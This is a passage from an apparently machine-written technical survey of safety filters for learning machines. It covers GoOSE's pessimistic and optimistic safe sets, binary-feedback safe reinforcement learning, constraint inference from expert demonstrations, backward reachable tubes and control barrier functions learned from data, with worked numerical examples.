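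### The pessimistic and optimistic safe sets

To certify points that nobody has visited, GoOSE also assumes that q is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance. If l(z) and u(z) are the lower and upper bounds at a point z in the current safe set, the filter applies two tests to another point x:

- x is pessimistically safe if l(z) − L·d(x, z) ≥ 0 for some such z.
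- x is optimistically safe if u(z) − L·d(x, z) − ε ≥ 0 for some such z, where ε is the accuracy to which the filter tries to learn q.

Suppose z is action A, with bounds of 0.1 and 0.9, L is 0.2 per metre and ε is 0.1. (The theory derives distance from the kernel, but this example uses metres.) A certifies every point within 0.5 metres, and points up to 4 metres away might still turn out safe. After an exact reading of 0.6, A certifies every point within 3 metres and the optimistic limit falls from 4 metres to 2.5, so A has now certified every point it could at this accuracy.

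The filter repeats the calculation outwards from the newly certified points. If each point in a chain of m points can be used to certify the next, one update certifies the whole chain, whereas an earlier algorithm by Turchetta and others needed m − 1 updates.

A machine can get stuck at a point that passes the first test. For example, a rover might roll down a ledge onto flat ground whose only exits are too steep. GoOSE therefore keeps a point only if the machine can reach it from the current safe set and return, passing only through points that meet the same test. The pessimistic set is then a safe set in the sense used earlier, because the machine can always return to its starting region.

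### How the filter settles a doubtful proposal

The filter restricts the task policy to proposals in the optimistic set and handles each one as follows:

1. If the proposal is in the pessimistic set, the machine executes it.
2. If not, the filter ranks the points that are optimistically safe but not yet certified. One ranking favours points on a cheap route to the proposal.
3. It looks for certified points where its interval for q is still wider than ε and where a good reading could certify one of the highest-ranked targets. It tests the most uncertain of these and updates the Gaussian process and both sets.
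4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the proposal enters the pessimistic set, and the machine executes it, or leaves the optimistic set. In the latter case the filter rejects it and asks for another.

*Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC* applies the same two sets to a controller's settings. In an illustration from that 2025 paper, the goal lies between the two sets at the fifth test. The algorithm reaches the goal at the fifteenth test and finds the best setting at the twenty-eighth.

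Besides passing or blocking proposed actions, GoOSE takes control of the machine to run tests, but only those needed to determine whether a proposed action is safe. Earlier methods such as SafeOpt also tested cautiously, but they tried to map the entire boundary of the safe set, even when the best action was already known to be safe.

### What GoOSE guarantees and how it performed

The safety theorem assumes a non-empty starting region that is safe and connected, a suitable bound on the noise, and a number B that limits how strongly q can vary relative to the kernel. (B bounds the norm of q in the kernel's function space.) The number of standard deviations must then be

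β = B + 4s√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where γ measures how much information the tests so far could have supplied. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every point the machine visits is safe. The probability covers the whole run.

Turchetta and colleagues also prove completeness, meaning that after a finite number of tests the filter has certified every point that a cautious expansion from the starting region could certify if it knew q to within ε. The bound on the number of tests grows with the size of the region, and it grows at least as fast as 1/ε² as ε shrinks. The filter does not certify safe points that lie beyond an unsafe gap the expansion cannot cross.

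In 800 simulated grid worlds, SMDP, an earlier algorithm that maps the whole safe set, needed about 2.5 times as many measurements as GoOSE. A second test used terrain models of 16 sites on Mars, with 64 pairs of start and goal. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the filter limited it to 25. GoOSE found a first path with 30 per cent of the measurements SMDP needed and 38 per cent of the computing time per step.

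A competing method, SEO, needed 38 per cent of the measurements. Its exploration cost was 0.7 per cent of SMDP's, compared with 12.7 per cent for GoOSE, but it took about five times as much computing time as SMDP and is not guaranteed to find a path when one exists.

Before the Mars filter began exploring, Turchetta and colleagues adjusted its kernel with 1,000 noisy measurements from random places on each map, which in reality might come from satellite images. In all the experiments, they also set β to 3 and used the intervals directly, without a Lipschitz constant. They say this is safe in practice and explores faster than the theoretical β, but it means the theorem does not cover the filter they tested.

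### Learning from yes-or-no feedback

Often nobody can measure a safety margin, and a person can only say whether an action was safe. *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) handles this case with a generalised linear model. The model gives each state-action pair a hidden score f = ⟨φ(s, a), w⟩, where φ is a known list of features and w is an unknown list of weights. A link function μ turns the score into the probability of a "safe" label. For yes-or-no labels, μ is usually the logistic function, μ(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ).

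The filter estimates w from the labels and subtracts a margin for uncertainty, which is wide for unfamiliar combinations of features. The resulting lower bound is loose when there are few labels, so the method calculates a second one from Lipschitz continuity and uses whichever is higher. The second bound starts from the known score of a conservative policy, such as driving a car at a low constant speed.

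Like any filter that works with a safe set, this one must also make sure that safe actions remain later. It therefore requires

ℓ(s, a) ≥ z + L₁[L₂(T − t) + (L₃ − 1)x],

where ℓ is the pessimistic score, z is the lowest acceptable score, T − t is the number of steps left, and x is how far the action departs from the conservative policy. The first term in the brackets allows for the drift that even the conservative policy cannot prevent. The second is the price of departing from it now. The condition assumes that the machine will follow the conservative policy from the next step on. If the task policy's action fails, the filter substitutes the nearest action that passes.

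Suppose the lowest acceptable probability of a safe label is 95 per cent, so z is about 2.94. Let the score drift by up to 0.02 per step, and let the chosen departure add 0.5 to the required score. With 40 steps left, the action needs a pessimistic score of 4.24, which corresponds to a probability of 98.6 per cent. With 10 steps left, it needs only 3.64, or 97.4 per cent, so the filter becomes more permissive as the episode nears its end.

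In 100 random grid worlds of 20 by 20 squares, the agent moved in its intended direction 80 per cent of the time. An agent that ignored safety took 26.8 unsafe actions on average. A filter that checked only the current action cut this to 3.3 and kept 86 per cent of the unfiltered agent's reward. Wachi and colleagues' filter allowed no unsafe actions and kept 76 per cent of that reward. The worlds were built to follow the generalised linear model, so the experiment did not test what happens when that model is wrong.

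The guarantee's theorem, as printed, multiplies 1 − μ(z), the chance of an unsafe label, over the remaining steps, but by the paper's own definitions it should multiply μ(z), the chance of a safe one. With that correction, a 95 per cent chance of a safe label at each step gives only about an 8 per cent chance of 50 safe labels in a row. To reach 95 per cent over all 50 steps, each step needs about 99.9 per cent, which requires z to rise to about 6.9. This calculation overstates the danger if the outcomes are fixed and the randomness comes from careless labelling.

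### When the model of the constraint is wrong

A Gaussian process with the wrong kernel can make wrong predictions with high confidence. Suppose actions A and B have a true correlation of 0.4, but the kernel implies 0.9. After the reading of 0.6 at A, the filter computes a lower bound of 0.22 for B and allows it, although the correct bound is −0.03. With the kernel above and no data yet, a length scale three times too long raises the correlation from 0.4 to 0.9.

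Later data may not reveal the mistake. The formula for σ² uses the positions of the measurements but not their values, so a surprising reading shifts the mean without widening the interval. GoOSE also keeps the highest lower bound it has calculated for each point. This is sound as long as every interval contains the true value, but if an early lower bound was too high, later evidence cannot reduce it.

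The theorem's protection against such errors depends on B, which an engineer has to supply. *PACSBO* (2024) notes that setting B too high may make the filter overly conservative, while setting it too low may make it unsafe. If the noise term in β is 1 and the engineer sets B to 2, the filter uses three standard deviations. If B should have been 5, the filter needed six. Action A already fails at three standard deviations, with a lower bound of −0.1.

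Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants they knew of had replaced the theoretical β with a rule of thumb, which voids the guarantee. The usual theoretical values can be so cautious that they stop exploration completely. Fiedler and colleagues propose a tighter β that still depends on B, and a separate algorithm whose safety depends on the Lipschitz constant instead of B.

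*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) replies that the Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as B. Its algorithm deliberately overestimates B from the data and has a safety proof. But no finite set of measurements can rule out a narrow spike between two of them, so any such estimate needs a further assumption.

If L is set to 0.2 per metre, an exact reading of 0.6 certifies 3 metres. But if q can fall by 0.4 per metre, the second half of that stretch may be unsafe. If the engineer cautiously sets L to 2 per metre, the same reading certifies only 30 centimetres, and a rover that moves in 10-metre steps can't expand its safe set.

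With yes-or-no labels, a wrong link function does the most harm where the filter needs the most confidence. Under the logistic link, an error of one percentage point in the rate of safe labels shifts the inferred score by about 0.04 when the rate is 50 per cent, by 0.2 at 95 per cent and by 1 at 99 per cent. A person who wrongly calls 3 per cent of safe actions unsafe would keep the rate of safe labels at or below 97 per cent, so a filter that demanded 99 per cent would refuse every action. A lenient person would cause the filter to miss hazards. In Wachi and colleagues' comparison, a method with a plain linear model of safety took 18.3 unsafe actions on average, but it also differed from their method in other ways.

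### Slippery ground, violation budgets and language models

GoOSE assumes that each action has one predictable outcome. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends it to robots that may skid. The robot may head for a point only if every place where it might end up is safe and allows a return to the safe set. An action can be used for the return if it has some chance of bringing the robot back there and no chance of taking it outside the acceptable points. The robot can then keep trying until it gets back.

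Their version for continuous spaces gives up the guarantee of return, so the robot may get stuck in a safe place. One remedy they offer is to multiply β by 0.99 repeatedly until the robot can move or β reaches a minimum. Lowering β from 3 to 2 takes 41 reductions and, if the model is right, raises the chance of a violation at a borderline point from about 0.1 to 2.3 per cent. The filter accepts this extra risk without any new information about the constraint. Shinde and colleagues suggest reporting the new value of β to the user before the robot moves.

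Other researchers allow violations up to a chosen rate. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) builds on a conformal method that raises β when violations exceed that rate and lowers it when they don't. With no excess, β is 0 and the filter relies on the mean alone. At an excess of 0.95, β is 1.96, and at 1 it is infinite, which leaves only a known safe fallback. The limit on the violation rate does not depend on the kernel. Allowing some violations suits a trial in which 1 per cent of patients may do slightly worse than under standard care, but not a rover that a single fall into a crater could destroy.

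*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies pessimistic bounds to language model training. The average harmlessness of every version of the model that runs during training, including the slightly altered versions used for tests, must stay above a threshold. Judges say whether each response is acceptable, a link function converts their answers into a safety margin, and the method subtracts an allowance for error. It then limits each update so that no margin can shrink by more than half.

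In a test on a model with 3 billion parameters, a small adapter left only eight numbers to train. None of the successive versions of the model had a negative estimated margin, compared with 43.5 per cent under an earlier method. However, helpfulness rose less, from 2.39 to 2.74, compared with 2.94 under the earlier method. The judges were simulated and followed the same link function that the method assumes. Each update used 256 judges for each of 1,024 responses, or about 79 million safety judgements over 300 updates.

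## Constraint beliefs inferred from demonstrations

Sometimes nobody can measure a safety margin or watch every run, but a careful expert can demonstrate the task. The demonstrations contain no violations, so they identify only safe states. Any evidence about forbidden states has to come from the routes the expert could have taken but didn't.

### What a detour reveals

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assume that an expert minimises a known cost, such as path length, while obeying every constraint. Any lower-cost trajectory that the machine could physically follow between the same start and goal must break a constraint, or the expert would have taken it. Their method samples such trajectories and divides the space into cells. Every cell on a demonstration is safe, and every sampled trajectory passes through at least one forbidden cell. An integer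 program then searches for a set of forbidden cells that satisfies these conditions.

An expert's detour shows that a shorter route is unsafe only if the expert is close enough to optimal. Suppose a demonstration takes six steps and the expert's routes are never more than 20 per cent longer than the shortest safe route. The shortest safe route then takes at least five steps, so a four-step route must be unsafe. If the expert's routes may be up to 50 per cent longer, the shortest safe route could take four steps, and the demonstration doesn't show that a four-step route is unsafe.

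The learner must also know what the expert was trying to achieve. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so most methods assume that the reward is known. Without that assumption, a learner could see a driver take a longer road for the view and wrongly infer that the shorter road is forbidden.

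A learner could penalize the avoided place instead of forbidding it, but the penalty may be too small to keep the agent away in new tasks. In an example adapted from Liu and colleagues, the shortest route earns 10, the next shortest earns 9, and the expert takes the longer one. A penalty of 1.5 on the shortest route would explain this choice. If the longer route earns only 8 in a new task, the agent takes the shortest route, which still earns 8.5 after the penalty, whereas a constraint would rule that route out.

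### Bayes' rule on a small grid

The Bayesian version replaces "must be unsafe" with a probability. For a constraint C and demonstrations D,

p(C | D) ∝ p(C) · p(D | C).

A common likelihood assumes that the expert usually picks short routes but sometimes a longer one. If n(τ) is the number of steps in route τ, then

p(τ | C) = exp(−βn(τ)) / Σ exp(−βn(τ′)),

where the sum runs over all routes τ′ that C allows. Routes that C forbids have probability zero. A larger β describes a more careful expert.

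Suppose walls leave two routes through a grid, a four-step route through cells A and B and a six-step detour that avoids both. At most one of the two cells is forbidden, and β is 1. If neither is forbidden, the expert takes the detour with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. If A or B is forbidden, the detour is the only route left, so its probability is 1.

| Candidate | Prior | After one detour | After two detours | After a trip to A |
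|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither forbidden | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| A forbidden | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0 |
| B forbidden | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.90 |

Repeating the detour does not show which of the two cells is forbidden, but one delivery to cell A, which is next to the start, does. The last column assumes that this delivery is equally likely under the two remaining candidates. A cell in a dead end, where the expert never has a reason to go, keeps its prior probability of being forbidden. If that probability is 0.1 and the filter's risk limit is 0.05, no number of such demonstrations will make the filter allow entry to the cell.

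The result also depends on β, which the engineer usually has to guess. With β = 0.5, one detour raises the probability that A is forbidden to only 0.24.

### Computing the posterior

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts with a uniform prior and looks for the single most likely constraint. After two detours on the grid, a filter that did this would have to break a tie. If it picked A, it would let the machine into B, at a risk of 47 per cent.

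Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the whole posterior distribution over constraints. Their algorithm repeatedly proposes a set of forbidden states, works out how a nearly optimal expert would behave under it, and calculates how probable the demonstrations are given that behavior. This produces a large sample of plausible constraint sets, and the fraction that forbid a given state estimates the probability that the state is forbidden. The method accepts imperfect demonstrations and even disconnected state-action pairs.

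Solving for a new policy at every proposal is slow, and Liu and colleagues note that researchers have tested the method mainly on discrete states. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) avoid repeatedly solving for a policy by asking the user to rank groups of demonstrations, which may include violations of different severity.

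*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that takes a confidence level from the user and returns a constraint that should be at least as strict as the true one at that level. It models a trajectory's feasibility with a Beta distribution and uses a low quantile instead of the mean. For example, Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both have a mean of 0.9, but their 5 per cent quantiles are about 0.72 and 0.85. More demonstrations narrow the distribution, so the low quantile rises even if the mean stays the same.

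### Keeping every constraint that fits

The 2020 method of Chou and colleagues keeps every constraint under which the demonstrations are locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve them. The expert therefore doesn't have to find the best possible path, and a driver who passes an obstacle on the longer side can still provide a usable demonstration.

The method describes obstacles as boxes, so a constraint is a list of box edges. An optimiser finds the largest block of edge values that fits the demonstrations, removes it, and repeats until no such values remain. With a uniform prior, probabilities are ratios of volumes. For example, if the top of an obstacle could be anywhere between 2 and 4 metres, a flight at 3.5 metres has a 75 per cent chance of clearing it.

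Chou and colleagues tested the belief in three planning problems:

- A quadrotor with 12 state variables carried a payload of unknown weight past an obstacle of unknown size, after one demonstration. It committed 0.54 violations on average. A planner that sampled constraints and obeyed as many as it could committed 1.30, and one that avoided only places known to be unsafe committed 9.10.
- A seven-joint arm moved from below a shelf to above it, after two demonstrations. On the way it hit a box that nobody had modelled. The sensor could tell only that some point on the end of the arm had touched something. No single box could explain all the data, so the method added a second box and planned again. The arm's total movement was 8.19 radians, compared with 18.24 without the demonstrations and 143.31 for an optimistic planner.
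- A quadrotor crossed a maze with five partly known obstacles, described by 30 numbers. The control cost was 1.28, compared with 6.29 for a planner that had to satisfy every possible constraint.

Computing the arm's belief took 20 minutes, and planning took another 5 to 20 minutes. This is far too slow for a filter that has to run before each action, so the belief would have to be computed in advance.

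### A Gaussian process from the optimality conditions

Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, model the constraint as a Gaussian process, g, which is zero or negative where the machine may go. This avoids assuming that obstacles are boxes, which few real ones are.

Their data come from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which any locally optimal solution of a constrained problem satisfies. Roughly, if the cost pulls a trajectory towards a shortcut and the trajectory doesn't move there, some constraint must be pushing back. The method works in three steps:

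1. At each moment of a demonstration, a linear program checks whether the known constraints, such as the dynamics and the control limits, can supply all of the push. If they can't, the unknown constraint must be active at that point, so g = 0 there.
2. The direction of the missing push gives the direction in which g increases, which points into the forbidden region. Further checks discard points where more than one direction would fit.
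3. The Gaussian process learns from the remaining zeros and directions. A penalty during training discourages it from calling any demonstrated state unsafe.

The tests used a car on hilly ground with a maximum altitude, a 12-dimensional quadrotor near a tree-shaped obstacle, and a three-link planar arm. Chou and colleagues also counted the states the model misclassified under a rule that classifies a state as safe only if the mean plus some number of standard deviations is at most zero. The planner did not use this rule, but a filter could.

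| Test | Wrongly called safe, mean only | Wrongly called safe, 2 standard deviations | Wrongly called unsafe, mean only | Wrongly called unsafe, 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.74% | 0.07% | 0.42% | 64.8% |
| Quadrotor, tree | 0.59% | 0.004% | 0.73% | 31.4% |
| Three-link arm | 1.40% | 0.01% | 0.66% | 70.6% |

The usual pessimistic bound nearly eliminates missed hazards here, but it causes very many false refusals. The main data points lie where a demonstration touched a boundary, so the model is uncertain about most of the map. This bound may suit a planner, which can stay near the demonstrated routes, but a filter behind a task policy that leaves those routes would refuse much of what the policy proposed.

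More informative demonstrations would help. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) samples possible constraints from the Gaussian process to decide which demonstrations to request next.

### From a belief to a check on one action

Most of these methods feed a planner, which chooses a whole trajectory, while a filter has to judge one proposed action. The conversion takes four steps:

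1. Predict the next state, or several possible next states with their probabilities.
2. Keep the features that the constraint depends on, such as position.
3. Find the probability that each predicted state is forbidden. With a sample of constraints, this is the share that forbid it. With the Gaussian process, it is Φ(μ/σ), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of g at that state and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
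4. Average over the predicted states, and refuse the action if the result exceeds the risk limit.

Suppose the risk limit is 0.05 and μ is −0.4. If σ is 0.2, the risk is Φ(−2), or about 0.02, and the filter allows the action. If σ is 0.5, the risk is Φ(−0.8), or about 0.21, and the filter calls its backup policy.

The one-step check loses information about how the risks at different states are related. If each of ten states has a 1 per cent chance of being forbidden, the chance that a path through all ten breaks the constraint ranges from 1 per cent, if the same candidate constraint forbids all ten, to 10 per cent, if a different candidate forbids each one. The one-step check gives a risk of 1 per cent at each state in either case. The 2021 planner computes the joint probability for the whole path before it adds a state.

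A filter could recover part of this information by keeping, for example, 100 sampled constraints and marking each one that the machine's path has broken or would break with the proposed action. It would refuse the action if the marked share exceeded the limit for the whole episode.

The check also covers only one step ahead. A planner rejects a fast approach to an obstacle because the trajectory later hits it. A filter can do the same only if it has the safe set for each sampled constraint, and computing 100 such sets for a 12-dimensional quadrotor is very hard. Even the maze planner needed extra conditions to avoid states from which a collision was inevitable.

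Conformal calibration cannot easily repair a bad belief here, because it needs recorded hazards and safe demonstrations contain none.

### Why the learned set is the backward reachable tube

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the learned set already contains the states from which failure is inevitable. In that case, the look-ahead problem disappears.

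In the earlier corridor example, the edge is at 6 metres and the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 1 metre to stop from 2 metres per second. A competent demonstrator therefore never passes 5 metres at that speed, although the robot can safely stand at 5.5 metres. A learner that compares what the demonstrator does with what the demonstrator could have done will conclude that being at 5.5 metres while moving at 2 metres per second is forbidden.

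The general argument compares two experts with the same goal, one who avoids only the failure set and one who avoids its whole backward reachable tube. Qadri and colleagues show that both have the same best policies. An expert who never fails must stay out of the tube, because failure is inevitable inside it, and an expert who stays out of the tube also avoids the failure set, which the tube contains. Safe demonstrations therefore cannot show which of the two sets the expert meant to avoid.

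This also limits the Bayesian methods. If the candidates include both a failure set and its tube, and episodes last long enough for an inevitable failure to happen, the demonstrations are equally likely under both, so only the prior can separate them. For example, a prior that allows only constraints on position rules out the tube whenever the tube depends on speed.

The main theorem concerns inverse constraint learning, in which an algorithm alternates between two tasks. It trains a learner to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint, then trains a classifier to tell the learner's states from the expert's. The classifier's output becomes the next constraint. In the first round there is no constraint, and the best classifier is

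c(s) = log(ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s)),

where ρ_L and ρ_E describe how often the learner and the expert visit state s. Both policies include some randomness. The unconstrained learner therefore visits every state at least occasionally, and the expert visits every state outside the tube but none inside it. Inside the tube ρ_E is zero and c is infinite. Outside it c is finite. The states with an infinite score are exactly the backward reachable tube.

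The assumption that the expert covers the entire safe region is strong. Any safe state the expert never visits also gets an infinite score, so poor coverage makes the learned set too large. Demonstrations of several tasks help because together they cover more states.

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car with a position and a heading, which had to avoid a circular obstacle of radius 1. The agile version could change its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5, and the sluggish version by 0.7. They trained experts on about 200 start-goal pairs for each car, ran the learning algorithm on the demonstrations, and computed the true tubes separately with a standard numerical solver.

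The learned sets resembled the true tubes, and the sluggish car's set was larger, as the theory predicts. The agile car's tube nearly matched the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that this explains why earlier researchers, who often used agile systems, believed they were recovering the failure set. They attribute the remaining errors to limited coverage. The test was small, with one obstacle and three state variables, but the argument does not depend on the size of the system.

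### Using the learned set on another machine

On the machine that produced the demonstrations, the tube is what a filter needs. The filter can check whether the next state lies inside it and refuse the action if it does, without a separate calculation of the safe set. (Barrier functions fitted to demonstrations serve a similar purpose.)

On another machine the same set can be wrong in either direction. Suppose the filter learned from the corridor robot above, so at 2 metres per second it lets a robot go as far as 5 metres:

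| Braking of the new robot | Stopping distance at 2 m/s | Correct limit | Learned limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 0.5 m | 5.5 m | 5 m | Refuses half a metre of safe states |
| 2 m/s² | 1 m | 5 m | 5 m | Correct |
| 1 m/s² | 2 m | 4 m | 5 m | Robot can stop a metre past the edge |

Liu and colleagues had argued that a constraint has an advantage over a learned penalty because the constraint does not depend on the dynamics. That is true of a constraint such as "do not pass 6 metres", but the tube does depend on the dynamics.

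Qadri and colleagues analyse transfer for planned policies. A planner that considers the entire trajectory accounts for the new robot's slow braking and starts braking at 4 metres. A constraint learned from a very agile robot therefore does not harm a planner for a less agile one. A one-step filter using that constraint is too lax because it does not look ahead.

They also conclude that a constraint learned from a moderately agile machine makes a planner for a sluggish one too cautious. Their argument about the two experts implies the opposite. The moderate machine's tube contains the failure set and lies inside the sluggish machine's tube, so the sluggish machine has the same best policies whichever of the three sets it must avoid. This suggests repairing the filter by treating the learned set as a failure set and recomputing the tube with the new machine's dynamics. For the robot that brakes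 at 1 metre per second squared, this gives the correct limit of 4 metres. The repair cannot help a more agile robot, because it can only enlarge the forbidden set.

For that case, Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations on several machines and keeping only the states that appear in every learned forbidden set. In the corridor, this would give the tube of the robot with the best brakes, which is closer to the failure set but still larger than it.

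### Learning from imagined shortcuts

Inverse constraint learning usually involves letting the learner try forbidden behaviour or using a data set in which another policy has done so. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that requires neither. The method fits a dynamics model to the expert's safe trajectories and uses it to predict what would have happened if the expert had acted slightly differently.

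The method takes a short stretch of a demonstration, randomly changes the actions and predicts the outcome. It then adds the predicted reward to an estimate of the reward the machine could still get afterwards. If the total is higher than for the expert's own actions, the method treats the altered stretch as unsafe. A neural network then learns the constraint from these stretches and from a simplified, one-step version of the optimality conditions.

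The reasoning is the same as in 2018, and Zhang and colleagues prove a version of it. If the expert is globally optimal and the predictions are exact, a stretch with a higher total must break the constraint at least once. In practice, the model is least reliable where the imagined actions depart from the demonstrations. Training also raises the average constraint score over the stretch, although the proof shows only that at least one step is unsafe. Some safe states may therefore end up with high scores.

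On four simulated mazes, the overlap between the new method's learned forbidden regions and the true ones averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also received data from possibly unsafe policies, averaged 0.43. Robots that planned with the new method's maps spent 4 to 9 per cent of their time in violation, compared with 14 to 21 per cent for ICSDICE. On five harder tasks with simulated walking and running robots, the researchers used the learned constraint to remove suspect examples from a policy's training data, not to block actions at run time, and average violations fell by 35 to 97 per cent.

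They also tested a simpler case with only one unknown, how far backwards a robot may move. From a single demonstration, a related method put the limit for a simulated running robot at −2.98, when the true value was −3. For a four-legged robot with the same limit, it found −2.05, which would cause false refusals over nearly a metre. ICSDICE found −3.99, an error of about the same size in the other direction, which would cause missed hazards.

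The neural version returns one score for each state and action, with no measure of epistemic uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues name uncertainty about the reward and the dynamics as future work.

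## Control barrier filters learned from expert demonstrations

A filter that only checks whether the next state is forbidden lets a machine run at full speed to the edge of the forbidden region, then stops it abruptly. A control barrier filter slows the machine as it approaches. Engineers have used such filters for walking robots, adaptive cruise control and spacecraft docking, usually with a failure set they could write down, but when they can't write one down, they have to learn the barrier from data.

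### The barrier condition and the quadratic program

A control barrier function h gives each state a number that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. The theory mostly covers machines whose motion has the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. Here ẋ is the rate of change of the state, f is the drift (the motion that happens without any control), and g(x)u is the effect of the action u. The function h is a valid barrier if every state offers some action that satisfies

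∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate at which h changes. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, and α(h) is often a constant times h. So h may fall quickly while it is large, but not at all on the boundary. Under some smoothness conditions, a machine that starts in the safe set and always obeys this inequality never leaves the set.

The filter looks for the action closest to the task policy's proposal:

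minimise ‖u − u_task‖² subject to the barrier condition.

This is the projection described earlier. The condition is linear in u, so the problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can usually solve within each control step. If a task policy trains with the filter in place, the projection also changes what the policy learns.

Suppose the corridor robot controls its speed u directly. Let h be the edge's position e minus the robot's position x, and let α(h) = h, a rate of 1 per second. Since h falls at exactly the robot's speed, the condition becomes u ≤ e − x. At 6 metres, with the edge taken to be at its posterior mean of 7.5 metres, the filter allows up to 1.5 metres per second. It passes a proposed speed of 1 metre per second and reduces a proposed speed of 2 to 1.5. The limit shrinks as the robot advances, so the robot approaches 7.5 metres without reaching it.

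If the edge is at the pessimistic bound of about 6.16 metres, two standard deviations below the mean, the speed limit at 6 metres is only 0.16 metres per second.

A gradual approach does not correct for a misplaced edge. At the highest speed allowed under the mean edge, the robot takes 1.1 seconds to pass 7 metres, where the risk rises to 0.4. Even under the pessimistic edge, it can creep past 6 metres.

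Finding a valid h is harder when the robot controls its acceleration. The distance e − x then falls at the robot's current speed, which the filter cannot change instantly, so the condition no longer depends on the action if h = e − x. If the robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared, h = e − x − v²/4 works, because v²/4 is the stopping distance at speed v. In the earlier braking example, with the robot at 5.5 metres and the edge at 6, this h is −0.5, which correctly places the robot outside the safe set. For more complicated machines, a valid h may be very hard to find by hand.

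### Fitting a barrier to sampled states

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, fit h to data from a machine with known dynamics. Each data point is a state x_i together with the action u_i that the expert took there. The method has three steps:

1. Draw a ball of radius ε around every expert state. Together the balls form a region D, and the engineer has to make sure that D contains no failure states.
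2. Place boundary samples in a thin layer around D. A computer can do this on a grid or at random, without the expert. The method treats these states as unsafe, although many of them may be safe.
3. Find a smooth h that is at least γ_safe at the expert states, at most −γ_unsafe at the boundary samples, and satisfies the barrier condition at each expert pair with γ_dyn to spare.

The last requirement uses the expert's action as proof that a suitable action exists. Robey and colleagues point out that an earlier method, which only learned to separate safe states from unsafe ones, had no such check, so its learned set could contain states from which no action would keep the machine inside it.

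Step 3 only constrains h at the samples. To cover the states in between, the samples must be dense and h must not change too fast. Let q be the left side of the barrier condition minus the right side, for a fixed action, and let L_h and L_q be the Lipschitz constants of h and q. If every point in the boundary layer lies within ε̄ of a sample, the requirements are

ε̄ < γ_unsafe / L_h, ε ≤ γ_safe / L_h and ε ≤ γ_dyn / L_q.

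For the first, h is at most −γ_unsafe at a boundary sample. Over a distance ε̄ it can rise by at most L_h · ε̄, which is less than γ_unsafe, so h stays negative throughout the layer. The other two work the same way.

Between the expert states and the layer, h has to fall from γ_safe to −γ_unsafe, which takes a distance of at least (γ_safe + γ_unsafe)/L_h. The method therefore does not require h ≥ γ_safe at expert states closer than this to the boundary samples.

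Suppose a person demonstrates positions in the corridor up to 5 metres. Let ε, γ_safe and γ_dyn be 0.1, let γ_unsafe be 0.3, and let h fall by 1 per metre. The region D ends at 5.1 metres, where h must be −0.3, so h = 4.8 − x. The filter therefore treats 4.8 metres as the edge, even though the person stood safely at 5 metres and the true edge is at 6 metres or beyond.

The barrier condition also restricts which demonstrations are usable. With a rate of 1, it requires u_i ≤ 4.7 − x_i at every expert state. At 5 metres, the person must therefore be walking back at 0.3 metres per second or faster, and the outward walk cannot provide an example of this. Robey and colleagues advise experts to demonstrate how to move away from the unsafe region. In one of their tests, some demonstrations start near the edge of the safe region and move inwards.

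If all the conditions hold, the learned safe set is not empty and lies inside D, and every state in D has an action that satisfies the barrier condition. This guarantee is deterministic, but it depends on the dynamics being correct and on D containing no failure states.

### What the guarantee costs

The number of samples needed to cover a region grows exponentially with the number of state variables, roughly as (r/ε)^d for a region of width r in d dimensions, sampled at spacing ε. Covering 5 metres of corridor at a spacing of 0.1 metres takes about 50 samples. The same ratio in six dimensions takes about 16 billion. Demonstrations help because they restrict the sampling to states the machine is likely to visit, but the number of samples still grows exponentially with dimension.

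Checking the Lipschitz constants can also be difficult. If h is a weighted sum of fixed features and α is linear, the fitting problem is convex and the engineer can calculate bounds. For a neural network, computing L_h exactly is NP-hard, and L_q also involves the gradient of h. The only general method Robey and colleagues knew for bounding how fast that gradient changes was to sample it after training, which gives an estimate rather than a proven bound. In practice, the engineer trains h, works out the constants and, if the conditions fail, adjusts the margins and retrains.

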